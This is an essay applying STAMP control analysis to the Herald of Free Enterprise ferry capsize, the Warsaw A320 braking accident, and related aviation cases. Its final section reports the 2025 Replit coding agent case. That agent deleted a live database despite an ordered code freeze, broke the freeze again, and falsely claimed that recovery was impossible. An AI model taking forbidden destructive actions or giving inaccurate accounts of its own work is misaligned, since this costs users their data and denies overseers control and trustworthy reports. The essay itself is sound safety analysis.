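The ship was also low at the bow that evening. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not rise far enough to reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew had filled ballast tanks in the bow to lower the deck to it. The ship sailed before they had restored its normal trim. As it accelerated, the bow wave rose above the sill of the open doorway.

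A ship resists tipping because, as it heels, the upward push of the water shifts towards the lower side and turns it back. At small angles, the strength of this effect depends on a distance called the *metacentric height*, which might be about 2 metres on a ferry. Loose water on a deck runs to the lower side and works against it. If the water covers a deck of length *l* and width *b*, and the ship displaces a volume *V*, it reduces the metacentric height by:

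*l* × *b*³ / (12 × *V*)

In round figures, a ferry of roughly the Herald's size has a deck 100 metres long and 20 metres wide and displaces 8,800 cubic metres. Water across that deck reduces the metacentric height by about 7.6 metres, so a ship that began with 2 metres can no longer stay upright. The formula does not include the water's depth, so a shallow layer is enough to start the heel.

The more water there is, the further the ship leans. With the same round figures, 200 tonnes of water, a layer about 10 centimetres deep, would hold the ship at a list of around 5 degrees, and 1,000 tonnes would hold it at nearly 25. As one side sinks, more of the open doorway goes under and the water comes in faster. A wall down the middle of the deck would have cut the 7.6 metres to 1.9, but it would have got in the way of the vehicles.

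In the court's reconstruction, the Herald lurched to port, perhaps as far as 30 degrees, and steadied briefly with the water gathered along its port side. More water then came through the bow, and the ship capsized.

The open doors did not make the capsize certain. Leveson notes that a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open a few years earlier and arrived without incident. She also cites speculation in the accident report that at less than 18 knots, and in deeper water, people on the vehicle deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them. A crew could therefore neglect the order without causing an accident, which helps to explain how the practice lasted.

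### Four people who could have closed or checked the doors

The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, had the job of closing the doors. After he had opened them on arrival and supervised the cleaning of the vehicle deck, the bosun, who was the senior seaman in charge of the deck crew, released him from work. Stanley fell asleep in his cabin, and the loudspeaker call to "harbour stations", which sent the crew to their posts for departure, did not wake him. At the inquiry he accepted that closing the doors had been his duty. In STAMP's terms, he was the actuator and did not receive the command.

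The bosun, Terence Ayling, was the last person on the vehicle deck. He put a chain across behind the final car once it was aboard. The doors could then have been closed, but he left them open. He told the court that it had never been part of his duties to close the doors or to make sure somebody was there to close them. Leveson writes that the accident report does not explain why nobody else closed them, but Ayling's answer partly explains it. The court thought he took a narrow view of his duties, and it praised his conduct in the rescue.

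His answer fits a pattern that Leveson takes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat, who found that accidents cluster where two people's or departments' responsibilities meet. At one steelworks, a signal showing transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it.

The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, had taken over as loading officer, so the 1984 instruction applied to him. Officers had come to interpret "ensure that the doors are secured" to mean they should check that somebody was at the controls or on his way there. Sabel thought he had seen Stanley coming, and went up to the bridge. The court judged his failure to be the most immediate of the faults that led to the disaster.

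The master, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator to show their position. He saw Sabel arrive but did not ask whether the ship was secure, and Sabel did not report that it was. Lewry then took the ship to sea. The court accepted that he could assume his crew were qualified for their duties, but held that he should not have assumed they had performed them.

Stanley never received the order that evening, Ayling believed it was addressed to somebody else, Sabel followed a weakened version, and Lewry assumed it had been carried out. An inquiry looking for someone to blame could stop at any of them. Stanley is the easiest to blame, but his lapse was the most ordinary. People oversleep, so if one man oversleeping can leave a door open and drown passengers, a second person needs to look at the door.

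### An order to be in two places

The 1984 instruction required the loading officer to stay on the vehicle deck until the doors were shut. The company's guide to bridge procedures required the officer of the watch, who might well be the same man, to be on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing. The crew could not close the doors until the last vehicle was aboard, usually just before departure, so an officer with both jobs could not obey both orders.

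In August 1982, one of the company's captains wrote to management that it was impractical for the officer of the watch to be on the bridge so early, because the chief and second officers were both fully occupied with loading. Two years later the company issued the instruction about the doors without resolving this conflict.

Staffing on the Zeebrugge route made matters worse. On the short crossing to Calais, these ships carried a master, two chief officers and a second officer. On the longer crossing to Zeebrugge, they carried a master and only two other officers, because the company reasoned that officers had more time to rest. But loading took as much attention at Zeebrugge as at Calais, so the ship had one officer fewer in the minutes before departure, when the crew was busiest.

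Officers were also under pressure to leave. In August 1986 the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge told his staff to press the first officer if he was not moving fast enough, and said that with a full load the ship should sail "15 minutes early". He later said he had only meant to motivate people, but the court had no doubt that deck officers felt they had no time to waste. Closing the doors took less than three minutes, and waiting for it would have delayed the chief officer's arrival on the bridge by about that long.

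When two orders conflict, people tend to drop the one whose neglect nobody will notice. The master could see whether his chief officer had arrived on the bridge, but nobody checked whether that officer had watched the doors close. Over time, "ensure that the doors are secured" came to mean "see that a man is on his way", which a loading officer could do and still reach the bridge. The written instruction still looked like a safeguard to staff in the company's offices.

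The 1984 instruction was right when taken alone, but given the bridge guide and the crew numbers, an officer could not carry it out as written. The fault was therefore partly an unsafe control action by the people who wrote the instruction and the guide. An analyst who examines each order separately will miss this, because each is sensible on its own.

### Silence as a report

The company's standing orders supported Captain Lewry's assumption. The orders, which did not mention the bow doors, required heads of department to report any deficiency likely to make their part of the ship unready for sea. If no report came by sailing time, the master would assume that the vessel was ready "in all respects".

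The court thought the drafter probably had equipment defects in mind, since the preceding order dealt with those. Masters applied it more widely and came to treat the absence of a message as confirmation that the ship was ready. The court called this a very dangerous assumption. Lewry's lawyers argued that he had only followed a system that all the Herald's masters used and the senior master had approved, and the court does not seem to have doubted that this was the practice.

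When a ship is about to sail, hundreds of things are in order, and a master who had to hear about each one would be likely to miss the one report that mattered. Reporting only exceptions avoids this. It works when the person who would report a problem is at his post, can see the problem and knows that he is responsible for reporting it. If that person is also responsible for the action, his absence can remove both the action and the warning. Stanley was supposed to close the doors, and he was also the most likely person to tell the bridge if they would not close. While he slept, the doors stayed open. The bridge received no report, but it received none on a normal departure either.

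The point can be put as a probability. How much a silence should change the master's opinion depends on this ratio:

P(silence if the doors are open) / P(silence if the doors are closed)

If a seaman would call the bridge nine times out of ten when the doors stuck open, and never when they had closed, his silence reduces the odds of open doors to a tenth of what they were. If he is asleep, he is silent in either case, and the master learns nothing from his silence. Lewry, the master, could not tell which of these situations he was in.

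A spoken report that the doors are closed removes this ambiguity, because someone who is absent cannot make it. A person can still say "doors closed" out of habit, but a false report at least requires somebody to say something untrue. On the Herald, the officer who would have had to make the report had left the deck too early to know whether the doors were closed.

### What the company knew

By March 1987 the company's ships had gone to sea with their bow or stern doors open at least five times. In October 1983 the assistant bosun of a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had failed to close both the bow and stern doors when it left Dover, apparently because he too had fallen asleep. Management knew of some of these incidents but did not tell the other masters. Lewry told the court that if he had known of any of them, he would have required a report that the doors were closed.

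Masters had also asked for a way to check from the bridge that the doors were closed. In June 1985 Captain Blowers of the Pride wrote that the bridge had no indication of whether the ship's most important watertight doors were closed, and suggested adding lights to the existing panel. He noted that the berths on both sides of the Channel were close to the open sea, so a delay in closing the doors could become a problem.

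The marine superintendent circulated the memorandum to other managers. One asked whether the bridge needed an indicator to show whether the seaman in charge was "awake and sober". Another wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" A third assumed that "the guy who shuts the doors" would report any problem to the bridge. Masters raised the matter again in 1986, and a manager replied that he saw no need to monitor the stern door from the bridge, because the seaman at the controls would be watching as it closed.

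All of these replies rested on the assumption that because the company paid a man to shut the doors, they were shut. The company's process model left out actuator failure, although at least one assistant bosun had already slept through a departure. The court thought that if managers had taken the 1985 request seriously, the lights might have been in place by early 1986 and might well have prevented the disaster. After the accident, the company fitted the lights to its other ships within days.

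Responsibilities were as poorly defined ashore as on the vehicle deck. When senior masters asked for definitions of the managers' roles, the marine superintendent answered that he preferred to let the roles evolve. A master with a safety concern therefore did not know who had to act on it, and nobody at headquarters was responsible for checking whether crews followed the 1984 instruction.

Leveson concludes that the people who decided on vessel design, berths, cargo, schedules and operation did not know how their decisions affected one another, and that each acted "reliably" on the information they had. This is fair to those who designed the berth or planned the timetable, but too generous to the managers who had the memorandum, because they dismissed the feedback the masters gave them.

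The court's report found fault at all levels of management, as the transport secretary, Paul Channon, told Parliament on the day he received it (Hansard, 1987). Sheen blamed Lewry, Sabel and Stanley individually and also accused the company of "staggering complacency", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck*. He suspended Sabel's certificate as an officer for two years and Lewry's for one.

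### Open doors or a mistaken captain?

An analyst using STAMP can describe the accident as an order that was not carried out, or as a captain's mistaken belief about his ship. Leveson's account leans towards the second. She writes that the captain "could only assume" that the doors were closed, because he couldn't see them and had no light to show their position. She does not use the case mainly to illustrate process models, but it fits her description of a process model that diverges from reality for lack of feedback. The captain's command to depart was unsafe because the doors were open.

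The master's mistake explains why the ship left the harbour and gathered speed, and why competent masters had done the same thing before. Every departure with the doors closed strengthened their belief that hearing no report meant the ship was ready to sail, and no signal warned them when the doors were open. The natural remedy is to give the master this information through lights on the bridge, a television camera, or a report that he must hear before sailing.

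To explain why the doors were open, one has to follow the order to close them from the company through the loading officer to the seaman at the controls. Orders conflicted, the ship carried too few officers, the crew were under pressure to leave, and the bosun thought closing the doors was not his job. The company could have made one person responsible for the doors, kept him there until they closed, carried enough officers and made closing the doors part of leaving the berth.

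Either set of remedies alone would probably have prevented this accident. If the ship had had warning lights but the work had not changed, Stanley would still have slept and the doors would have stayed open, but Lewry would have seen the warning and waited. If there had been no lights but the loading officer had stayed, Sabel would have closed the doors himself, and Lewry would have sailed on an assumption that happened to be true. The accident alone therefore can't show which reading is right, though the difference between them would matter if something else went wrong.

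| Remedy | Nobody comes to close the doors | The doors jam partly open | The light wrongly shows "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loading officer stays until the doors are shut | He closes them or calls someone | He sees it, but has to tell the bridge | No effect on his own view of the doors |
| The master waits for a spoken report | None comes, and the ship waits | He learns of it if the person reporting has looked | The report can contradict the light |
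| A light on the bridge shows the doors' position | It shows "open" | It shows "open" if the sensor is in the right place | No protection |

The last column describes a real risk. Leveson describes the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, whose outside handle could appear to be in the correct position even when ground staff had closed the door improperly. The cockpit warning could also fail. In June 1972 one of these doors opened over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables, but the pilot landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a change that would stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people.

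Treating the DC-10 and Herald accidents as failures to carry out an order is useful only if the investigator also asks why one person's lapse could defeat the order. An investigator who asks only who failed to carry it out will blame the baggage handler or Stanley, and the remedy will be to find someone more careful.

Indicator lights do not stop a ship either; somebody has to notice them and act, as with Knight Capital's position limit, which was not linked to a block on trading. On balance, the execution reading deserves priority because execution comes earlier in the sequence, and a closed door is safe whatever the master believes. The argument for the feedback reading is that even well-organised execution will sometimes fail, and a ferry operator makes enough departures for rare failures to happen. Leveson's remark that no control system performs better than its measuring channel applies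 to the company as much as to the bridge, because the company never measured how often crews left the doors unwatched and so could not have known.

### New rules and a failed prosecution

The transport secretary told Parliament that the government had followed up Sheen's recommendations in the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and at least eight sets of regulations (Hansard, 1990). According to BTW Media, British rules made crews close the doors at the berth and explicitly report that they had done so, and required door indicators on the bridge. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, added fail-safe door indicators and monitoring for leaks. The rules took remedies from both readings. Closing the doors at the berth protects the order from the pressures of departure, and the master can check from the report and indicators whether anyone has carried it out.

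International rules let a ship leave the berth with its doors open if they cannot be closed there, for example because a bow visor needs room to swing. The ship may move only as far as it must before closing them. Without this exception, the rule would have repeated the company's mistake, because some crews could not have obeyed it.

Government surveyors continued to examine British passenger ships every year and added random general inspections, according to a minister (Hansard, 1988). A surveyor can confirm that a light works, but can less easily tell whether an officer stays on the vehicle deck at six o'clock on a busy evening. The International Safety Management Code, which became compulsory for passenger ships in 1998, requires each operator to maintain a safety management system that outsiders can audit, although an audit can end up checking only that the documents exist. The operator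 must also name a person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. Under such a system, Captain Blowers could have sent his memorandum to that person.

Rules about doors do not address the danger of water on an open vehicle deck. In September 1994 the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic after the sea tore off its bow visor, and 852 people died. In 1996 a group of northern European countries agreed that roll-on roll-off passenger ships should be able to survive with up to half a metre of water on a damaged vehicle deck. That requirement protects passengers even if the order to close the doors, the report and the light all fail.

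Prosecutors charged the company, by then renamed P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven people with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge, Mr Justice Turner, ruled that a company could in principle commit manslaughter, a significant step in English law. Later that year he directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped the case against the other two.

The company could be convicted only if at least one person senior enough to embody it was personally guilty, so the prosecution could not add together the smaller faults of several managers. It also had to prove that the risk of sailing with open doors would have been obvious to a careful person in the trade, and masters gave evidence that it had not occurred to them. Those masters worked in a system that had not told them about the earlier incidents. BTW Media points out that the acquittals did not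 overturn the inquiry's findings about management.

An analyst using STAMP would expect such a prosecution to be difficult, because the fault lay largely in the interactions between people: two conflicting orders, an unauthorised practice and memoranda that no one had to answer. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need for prosecutors to find one guilty director. A company now commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, provided that senior management played a substantial part.

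## Warsaw, 1993: braking commands withheld by the aircraft's own logic

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an earth bank 90 metres further on. The captain in the right-hand seat and one of the 64 passengers died. The pilots had tried to brake as soon as the first wheel touched, but too little weight was resting on the wheels, and for nine seconds the aircraft's logic blocked the equipment that should have slowed it. Unlike the call to close the doors on the Herald of Free Enterprise, which the man responsible slept through, the pilots' commands were received, but a controller one level down held them back.

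The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the crew's decisions as the cause and adds that the aircraft's design limited their use of the brakes. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) models the landing to find out how much each factor mattered. Leyman, a British engineer with earlier connections to Airbus, had to guess some of the aerodynamic figures, so the distances he calculated are estimates.

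### What counted as a landing

An A320 has three ways of slowing down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which presses the aircraft onto its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the software releases them only when sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. The Polish investigators give these conditions:

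| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, which takes at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or both main wheels turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Both main wheels turning faster than 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

The investigators also write, in another passage, that the brakes needed a wheel speed of 72 knots.

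A cold front was crossing the airport as the aircraft came in. The tower reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, but by touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots. Crews who had landed earlier had warned of wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to fly up to 20 knots faster in such conditions. At 50 feet the aircraft was flying at 159 knots, about 29 knots above its reference speed. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

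At that speed the wings still carried most of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. Leyman estimates that only 7.3 tonnes rested on the ground at first contact, while the two shock absorbers together needed 12.6. He calculates that the braking sequence would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level. The alternative condition for the spoilers, wheel speed, was not met because three of the four main tyres were badly worn and aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water without spinning up.

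The design was also circular. The spoilers would have removed the lift and put weight on the wheels, but the logic required that weight before it would deploy them. At normal landing speed, enough weight settles on the wheels to avoid this problem. At Warsaw, drag first had to slow the aircraft until the wings lost enough lift for its weight to settle on the wheels.

| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along the runway | Ground speed |
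|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main wheels touch | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 3 | Nose wheel touches | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
| 4 | Pilots have set the levers to full reverse | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 9 | Left shock absorber compresses, which releases spoilers and reversers | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 12 | Reversers start to act | 1,756 m | 144 knots |
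| about 13 | Wheel brakes start to act | 1,830 m | 136 knots |
| 14 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

### The runway lost in nine seconds

While an aircraft waits for its brakes, dead time turns into distance:

runway lost = speed × dead time

The aircraft was moving at 170 knots at first contact. Over the next nine seconds it travelled 755 metres, and drag slowed it to 154 knots. That distance was over a quarter of the runway, and it left 1,275 metres in which to stop.

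The delay lengthened the stop by roughly 425 metres rather than the full 755, because drag slowed the aircraft from 170 knots to 154 during the wait. The distance needed to stop from a speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a* is *v*²/2*a*. The investigators measured an average deceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared over the whole roll. At that rate, stopping takes about 1,820 metres from 170 knots and about 1,490 from 154, so the drag offset about 330 of the 755 metres.

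Leyman's model gives nearly the same figure by a different method. He puts the distance for a complete stop at 3,160 metres from the start of the runway, and at 2,745 metres if the braking sequence had started once the nose wheel and one main wheel were down. The aircraft would then have stopped 415 metres sooner, with 55 metres of runway to spare. In his discussion he gives 2,510 metres for this change of logic, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.

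The same arithmetic applies to any harm that builds up while somebody tries to stop it:

harm ≈ rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act)

Splitting the delay this way shows where a repair would help. At Warsaw, the pilots set the reverse thrust levers four seconds after first contact, and the reversers started to act eight seconds later. Quicker pilots would have gained nothing, because the release depended on the left shock absorber. Knight Capital traded about 8.8 million shares a minute for 45 minutes. Cutting the router off from the market would presumably have taken effect within moments, so almost all the delay lay in detecting the fault and deciding what to do, and a faster off switch would have saved very little. Acting ten minutes sooner would have prevented trades in about 88 million shares.

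Reducing the rate helps as much as reducing the delay, and sometimes it also shortens the delay. Leyman calculates that if the crew had stayed within Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind, the lower airspeed would have let both shock absorbers compress at once with the wings level, and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres.

The formula needs care when the rate of harm changes, as it did on the Herald, where water entered faster as the ship leaned over. If the rate doubles every hour, one more hour of delay more than doubles the total harm, so the last step in the chain adds the most even when it takes no longer than the others.

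### Acting early and deciding lower down

The A320 uses both of Leveson's remedies for delay, which are acting on a prediction and delegating control to a lower level. Pilots arm the ground spoilers before landing so that they extend automatically, without the delay of the pilots' reaction time.

Acting on an expected disturbance without waiting for feedback is called *feedforward*. The crew had the information they needed to do this. The instruments showed the tailwind, as did the gap of about 20 knots between airspeed and ground speed near the end of the approach. The aircraft's manual set a tailwind limit of 10 knots. The investigators concluded that a go-around was "justified and still feasible", and that the pilots had not worked out whether the runway was long enough for their speed.

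Predicting the landing distance was difficult. The tower's wind figures were out of date, as one would expect with feedback delays, and they contradicted the instruments. Lufthansa's manual warned that touching down too fast could lengthen the roll by about 25 per cent, but it gave no method for calculating the distance at the extra speed it allowed. It also had no figures for tailwinds above 10 knots.

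Leveson describes how two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios whose transmissions the helicopters could not receive. Commanders had given the F-15 pilots a list of friendly aircraft for which they should switch to the older mode, but the list omitted the Black Hawks. One more line in that instruction would have provided feedforward, making up in advance for the feedback that the pilots could not get in the air.

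The landing logic is an example of delegation. Sensors on the landing gear are close to the controlled process, and in a normal landing they register touchdown without waiting for a pilot to notice it. But delegation shortens a delay only if the lower level detects the change sooner. At Warsaw the logic detected touchdown later than the pilot, who tried the brakes right after the first contact, because it depended on a load that grew only as the aircraft lost speed.

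### Whose command failed?

From the pilots' perspective, this was inadequate execution, because their command was correct but took effect too late. The pilot understood only that the brakes were not working, and asked his colleague to help.

One level down, withholding the braking was an unsafe control action by the landing logic, whose process model did not show that the aircraft had landed. Leveson classifies the case this way in both 2004 and 2011. She lists a computer that overrides the pilots' braking as an example of a process model that differs from the real state of the process, rather than as a failure of execution.

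Airbus and Lufthansa gave pilots different instructions for wind shear. Lufthansa allowed 20 extra knots on the approach and Airbus 15. According to Leyman, the logic worked as intended up to about 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which left a margin of 8 knots under Airbus's rule but only 3 under Lufthansa's, in weather with strong gusts. The crew exceeded both limits. Lufthansa's instruction also allowed the extra speed only if the landing distance permitted it. The crew added the speed but did not apply the condition about distance, which is improper execution of an instruction that the airline had made hard to follow.

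Whether the accident is a case of a correct command that did not take effect also depends on which of the pilots' commands one picks. The Polish investigators found the decision to land wrong. On that reading, the accident began with an unsafe control action in the cockpit, and the blocked brakes came afterwards. Leyman thinks it is not useful to look for a single cause, because removing any one of the excess speed, the standing water or the braking delay would have kept the aircraft on the runway.

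As at Knight Capital, the repair depends on the level examined. Looking at the crew suggests an override, looking at the logic suggests a better test for being on the ground, and looking at the two companies suggests agreeing on one speed limit. Making only one of these repairs leaves a gap. For example, if Airbus improved only the logic, an airline could write a manual that used up the new margin.

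### Orders in the form of objectives

The designers wanted to keep the spoilers and reversers from ever deploying in flight. Sensors cannot measure "in flight" directly, so the designers replaced the objective with a test of whether each main landing gear carried at least 6.3 tonnes. Someone has to make a similar translation whenever an order states a purpose but not a method, as most orders to people and agencies do.

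Leveson describes two styles of control over a lower level. Under *oversight*, the higher level prescribes what to do and checks that it happens. Under *insight*, it sets objectives, and the lower level interprets them to suit local conditions. She does not oppose insight, and thinks lower levels may have to adapt their orders when technology changes faster than the rules. But the official reports on three lost spacecraft (a Milstar satellite, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander) all noted a poor transition from oversight to insight.

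The Milstar loss came from a typing error in a data tape for the launch rocket's control software. Several groups shared testing and assurance, and each wrongly assumed that another had tested the software with the actual tape. Nobody refused or broke an order, because every group could believe that it had met the objective as it understood it.

Leveson's conditions for managing by objectives follow from cases like this. The higher level has to write down the criteria it wants used for decisions and have a reliable way to pass them down. Someone then has to formally evaluate how particular decisions affect the objectives, with feedback on how well the lower level is meeting them. If the criteria aren't stated, the lower level will use its own. An agency with a duty to prevent serious harm, for example, has to decide how much evidence counts as serious, and it may set that threshold to protect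 itself from acting too early. The time an institution spends setting the threshold adds to the delay.

The Warsaw flight was a test for the captain in the left-hand seat, who had not flown for 90 days. The captain in the right-hand seat was both his examiner and the aircraft's commander. The investigators found that the examiner had allowed him too much independence and had not warned him that the tailwind was far above the limit. A pilot under examination has to make his own decisions, so some independence was unavoidable, but the commander still had to step in when a decision went past a limit.

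The landing logic could only keep applying the test until the aircraft passed it, whereas a clerk or controller can notice that a test is giving an absurd result and ask a superior what was intended.

### When a lower level should block an order

The case for the block is strong. According to Leveson, designers included it to prevent reversers from deploying accidentally in flight, the presumed cause of an earlier accident. Pilots sometimes pull the wrong lever, and a block that works every time protects against this better than a warning in a manual. The investigators found that the first contact had given the Warsaw pilots the false impression that both sides were down. Simply obeying the crew would have produced the right result there, but the crew's commands rested on a partly wrong belief.

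But a wrong test result is dangerous when nobody can override it. In September 2008 the tyres of a Learjet 60 burst during take-off in South Carolina, and the pilots tried to stop. Thomas (2018), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, explains that debris damaged the sensors that showed the aircraft was on the ground. The software then treated it as flying, ignored the commands for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. Four people died. As at Warsaw, the computer did what its designers had specified.

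A block on commands is worth having if it prevents more harm by stopping wrong commands than it causes by withholding correct ones. Reverse thrust in the air can destroy an aircraft, while a few seconds' wait after landing usually uses up only runway that the aircraft did not need. This favours a strict test. But the harm from waiting depends on how much runway is left, and the A320's logic applied the same test on a long dry runway as on a short wet one.

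Thomas's slides suggest why engineers can overlook a failure to deploy after landing. He lists the checks they typically make: duplicated sensors, a quick response to inputs, no deployment after a single sensor fault, and no deployment until several sensors agree. These checks guard against deployment at the wrong time or confirm a quick response once the sensors agree. None of them covers an aircraft that has landed while its sensors still disagree. STPA includes that case by default, because failing to give a needed command is one of its four types of unsafe control.

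A system that blocks commands can still let its operators override the block. The A320's crew could do this for the wheel brakes by switching off the anti-skid system, though two pilots were unlikely to think of it in the seconds available. They had no override for the spoilers and reversers. The investigators asked Airbus to analyse whether it could provide one for emergencies. An override brings back some of the risk that the block was meant to remove, so designers would have to make it hard to use by accident but quick enough to help an aircraft moving at 80 metres a second.

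The lower level can also report that it has not acted. Leveson recommends that when an aircraft's computer cannot carry out a command within a set time, it should either alert the pilot to the delay or cancel the sequence and report the cancellation. She also warns that a stream of messages at a busy moment is dangerous. Landing is a busy moment, but a single signal that the aircraft was not yet "on the ground" would have told the Warsaw crew why the brakes did not respond, although they probably could not have used the information in time.

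### What Airbus changed

After the accident, Airbus lowered the load required on each main leg from 6.3 tonnes to 2, according to Thomas. Leyman estimated that 7.3 tonnes rested on the ground at first contact, so a level landing at the same excessive speed would have met the new condition at once. At the bank angle the pilot was holding, the left leg would probably have reached 2 tonnes within a few seconds. The shock absorber overcame its own friction and began to move at 6.3 tonnes, so the change presumably involved the landing gear as well as the software.

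Leyman, relying on informal contacts, mentions two other measures. Lufthansa temporarily advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, since full flap adds lift close to the ground. Airbus introduced logic that removes part of the lift immediately at touchdown but leaves enough for the pilots to abandon the landing. The Airbus change addresses the circular dependency in the original design, because the aircraft no longer needs its full weight on the wheels before it can start reducing the lift that keeps weight off them.

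A weight-on-wheels condition can still block a correct command, including a command to stow the thrust reversers rather than deploy them. At Copenhagen on 8 April 2022, an A320 bounced several times on landing, the reversers deployed, and the captain decided to take off again. AIB Denmark's *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022* (2024) explains that the left wheels were off the ground when he set the thrust, and the engine software did not allow a reverser to stow without weight on the wheels, so the left reverser stayed open. The crew briefly lost full control and narrowly avoided leaving the runway before they flew a circuit on one engine and landed. Aircraft block reverser deployment in the air because an open reverser is dangerous there, but in this case the block on stowing kept a reverser open in flight.

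## A coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze, 2025

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything. The agent belonged to Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. It was a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands. The agent took an action its user had forbidden, unlike the aircraft at Warsaw in 1993, whose logic withheld braking that the pilots had ordered.

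The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software founders. He had ordered a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software. Fortune (2025) calls it a "code and action freeze" that barred any change to production systems, which hold live data.

### What Lemkin and Replit agree on

Lemkin, who was describing his experiment on X as it ran, wrote on 18 July that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 of companies. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable. The same day Lemkin complained on X that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service. Seconds later the agent broke the freeze again, according to his posts quoted in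 The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

The reason for the deletion is much less certain. The widely repeated explanation that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty comes from the agent's own replies to Lemkin. A language model composes such an explanation when asked, and nothing shows that it matches what led to the command. Lemkin's question also supplied much of the answer, since Tom's Hardware quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze. A log of the commands would be better evidence than the agent's confession. NDTV reported that Masad promised a post-mortem to determine exactly what had happened, so Replit had not settled the question at that point either.

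It is also unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them with the agent's changes to code during the freeze. In The Register, his remark about them follows a complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Repeating an order in capitals did not make the agent obey it, but these accounts do not establish that Lemkin had forbidden deletion eleven times.

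### The wrong claim about recovery

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, because Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tested this claim and reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked, which makes it the best-documented of the agent's false statements.

Replit had introduced snapshots of both code and data in May 2025, according to Neon, the database company that supplied the technology. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide also described a rollback that reversed database changes. SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That lack of access is enough to explain the agent's confident wrong answer without supposing that it meant to deceive Lemkin, although he called it lying.

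Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune credits Lemkin. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes Fast Company, which credits Replit. Both may be right, since Lemkin used Replit's function to restore the data.

In STAMP's terms, the agent was both the actuator and Lemkin's source of feedback about what it had done, as the seaman in charge of the doors on the Herald of Free Enterprise was for his ship's officers. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim about its own actions.

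### An instruction and a permission

The freeze existed only as Lemkin's written order in the agent's conversation, next to the task, the code and the error messages. A language model acts by producing more text based on the conversation so far, and some of that text may be a command. The order could make a forbidden command less likely, but the agent could still issue one.

The agent also had direct access to the live data. Lemkin had assumed that Replit kept separate databases for trying things out and for the finished app, but there was only one.

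Permissions work differently because the database itself checks them. Each account has a list of operations it may carry out, and the database rejects any others. The table shows, for each arrangement, what happens to a command to delete every record.

| Step | Freeze as an instruction | Freeze as a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sets the freeze | Lemkin types that nothing may change | An administrator removes the right to delete from the agent's account |
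| The model chooses its next action | The freeze is part of the text it works from | The model may not have any text about the freeze |
| The model produces the delete command | Nothing compares the command with the freeze | Nothing compares it at this point either |
| The command reaches the database | The account may delete, so the database obeys | The account may not delete, so the database returns an error |
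| Afterwards | The records are gone | The records remain, and the error shows that the agent tried |

The model can make the same mistake in both columns, and only the fourth step determines whether it matters. The database's permission check also does not depend on how the model interprets "code freeze", which it might take to cover program files but not the data they use.

Lemkin's order was correct and reached the agent, but it failed because the actuator did not act as he assumed. His process model was wrong on two points. He expected the agent to treat the order as binding, and he expected a mistake in development not to affect live data. The records would have been protected if either belief had been true, but an ordinary database setting could have made only the second one true.

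### What Replit changed

Replit began separating development and production databases within days. The change started in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It would have prevented the loss of Lemkin's live records but would not have enforced his freeze, since the agent could still have changed the code and wiped the development database.

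Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a separate read-only copy. However, if the agent removes a table during development, that change reaches production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. Replit's separation would not necessarily protect an outside database that a user connects.

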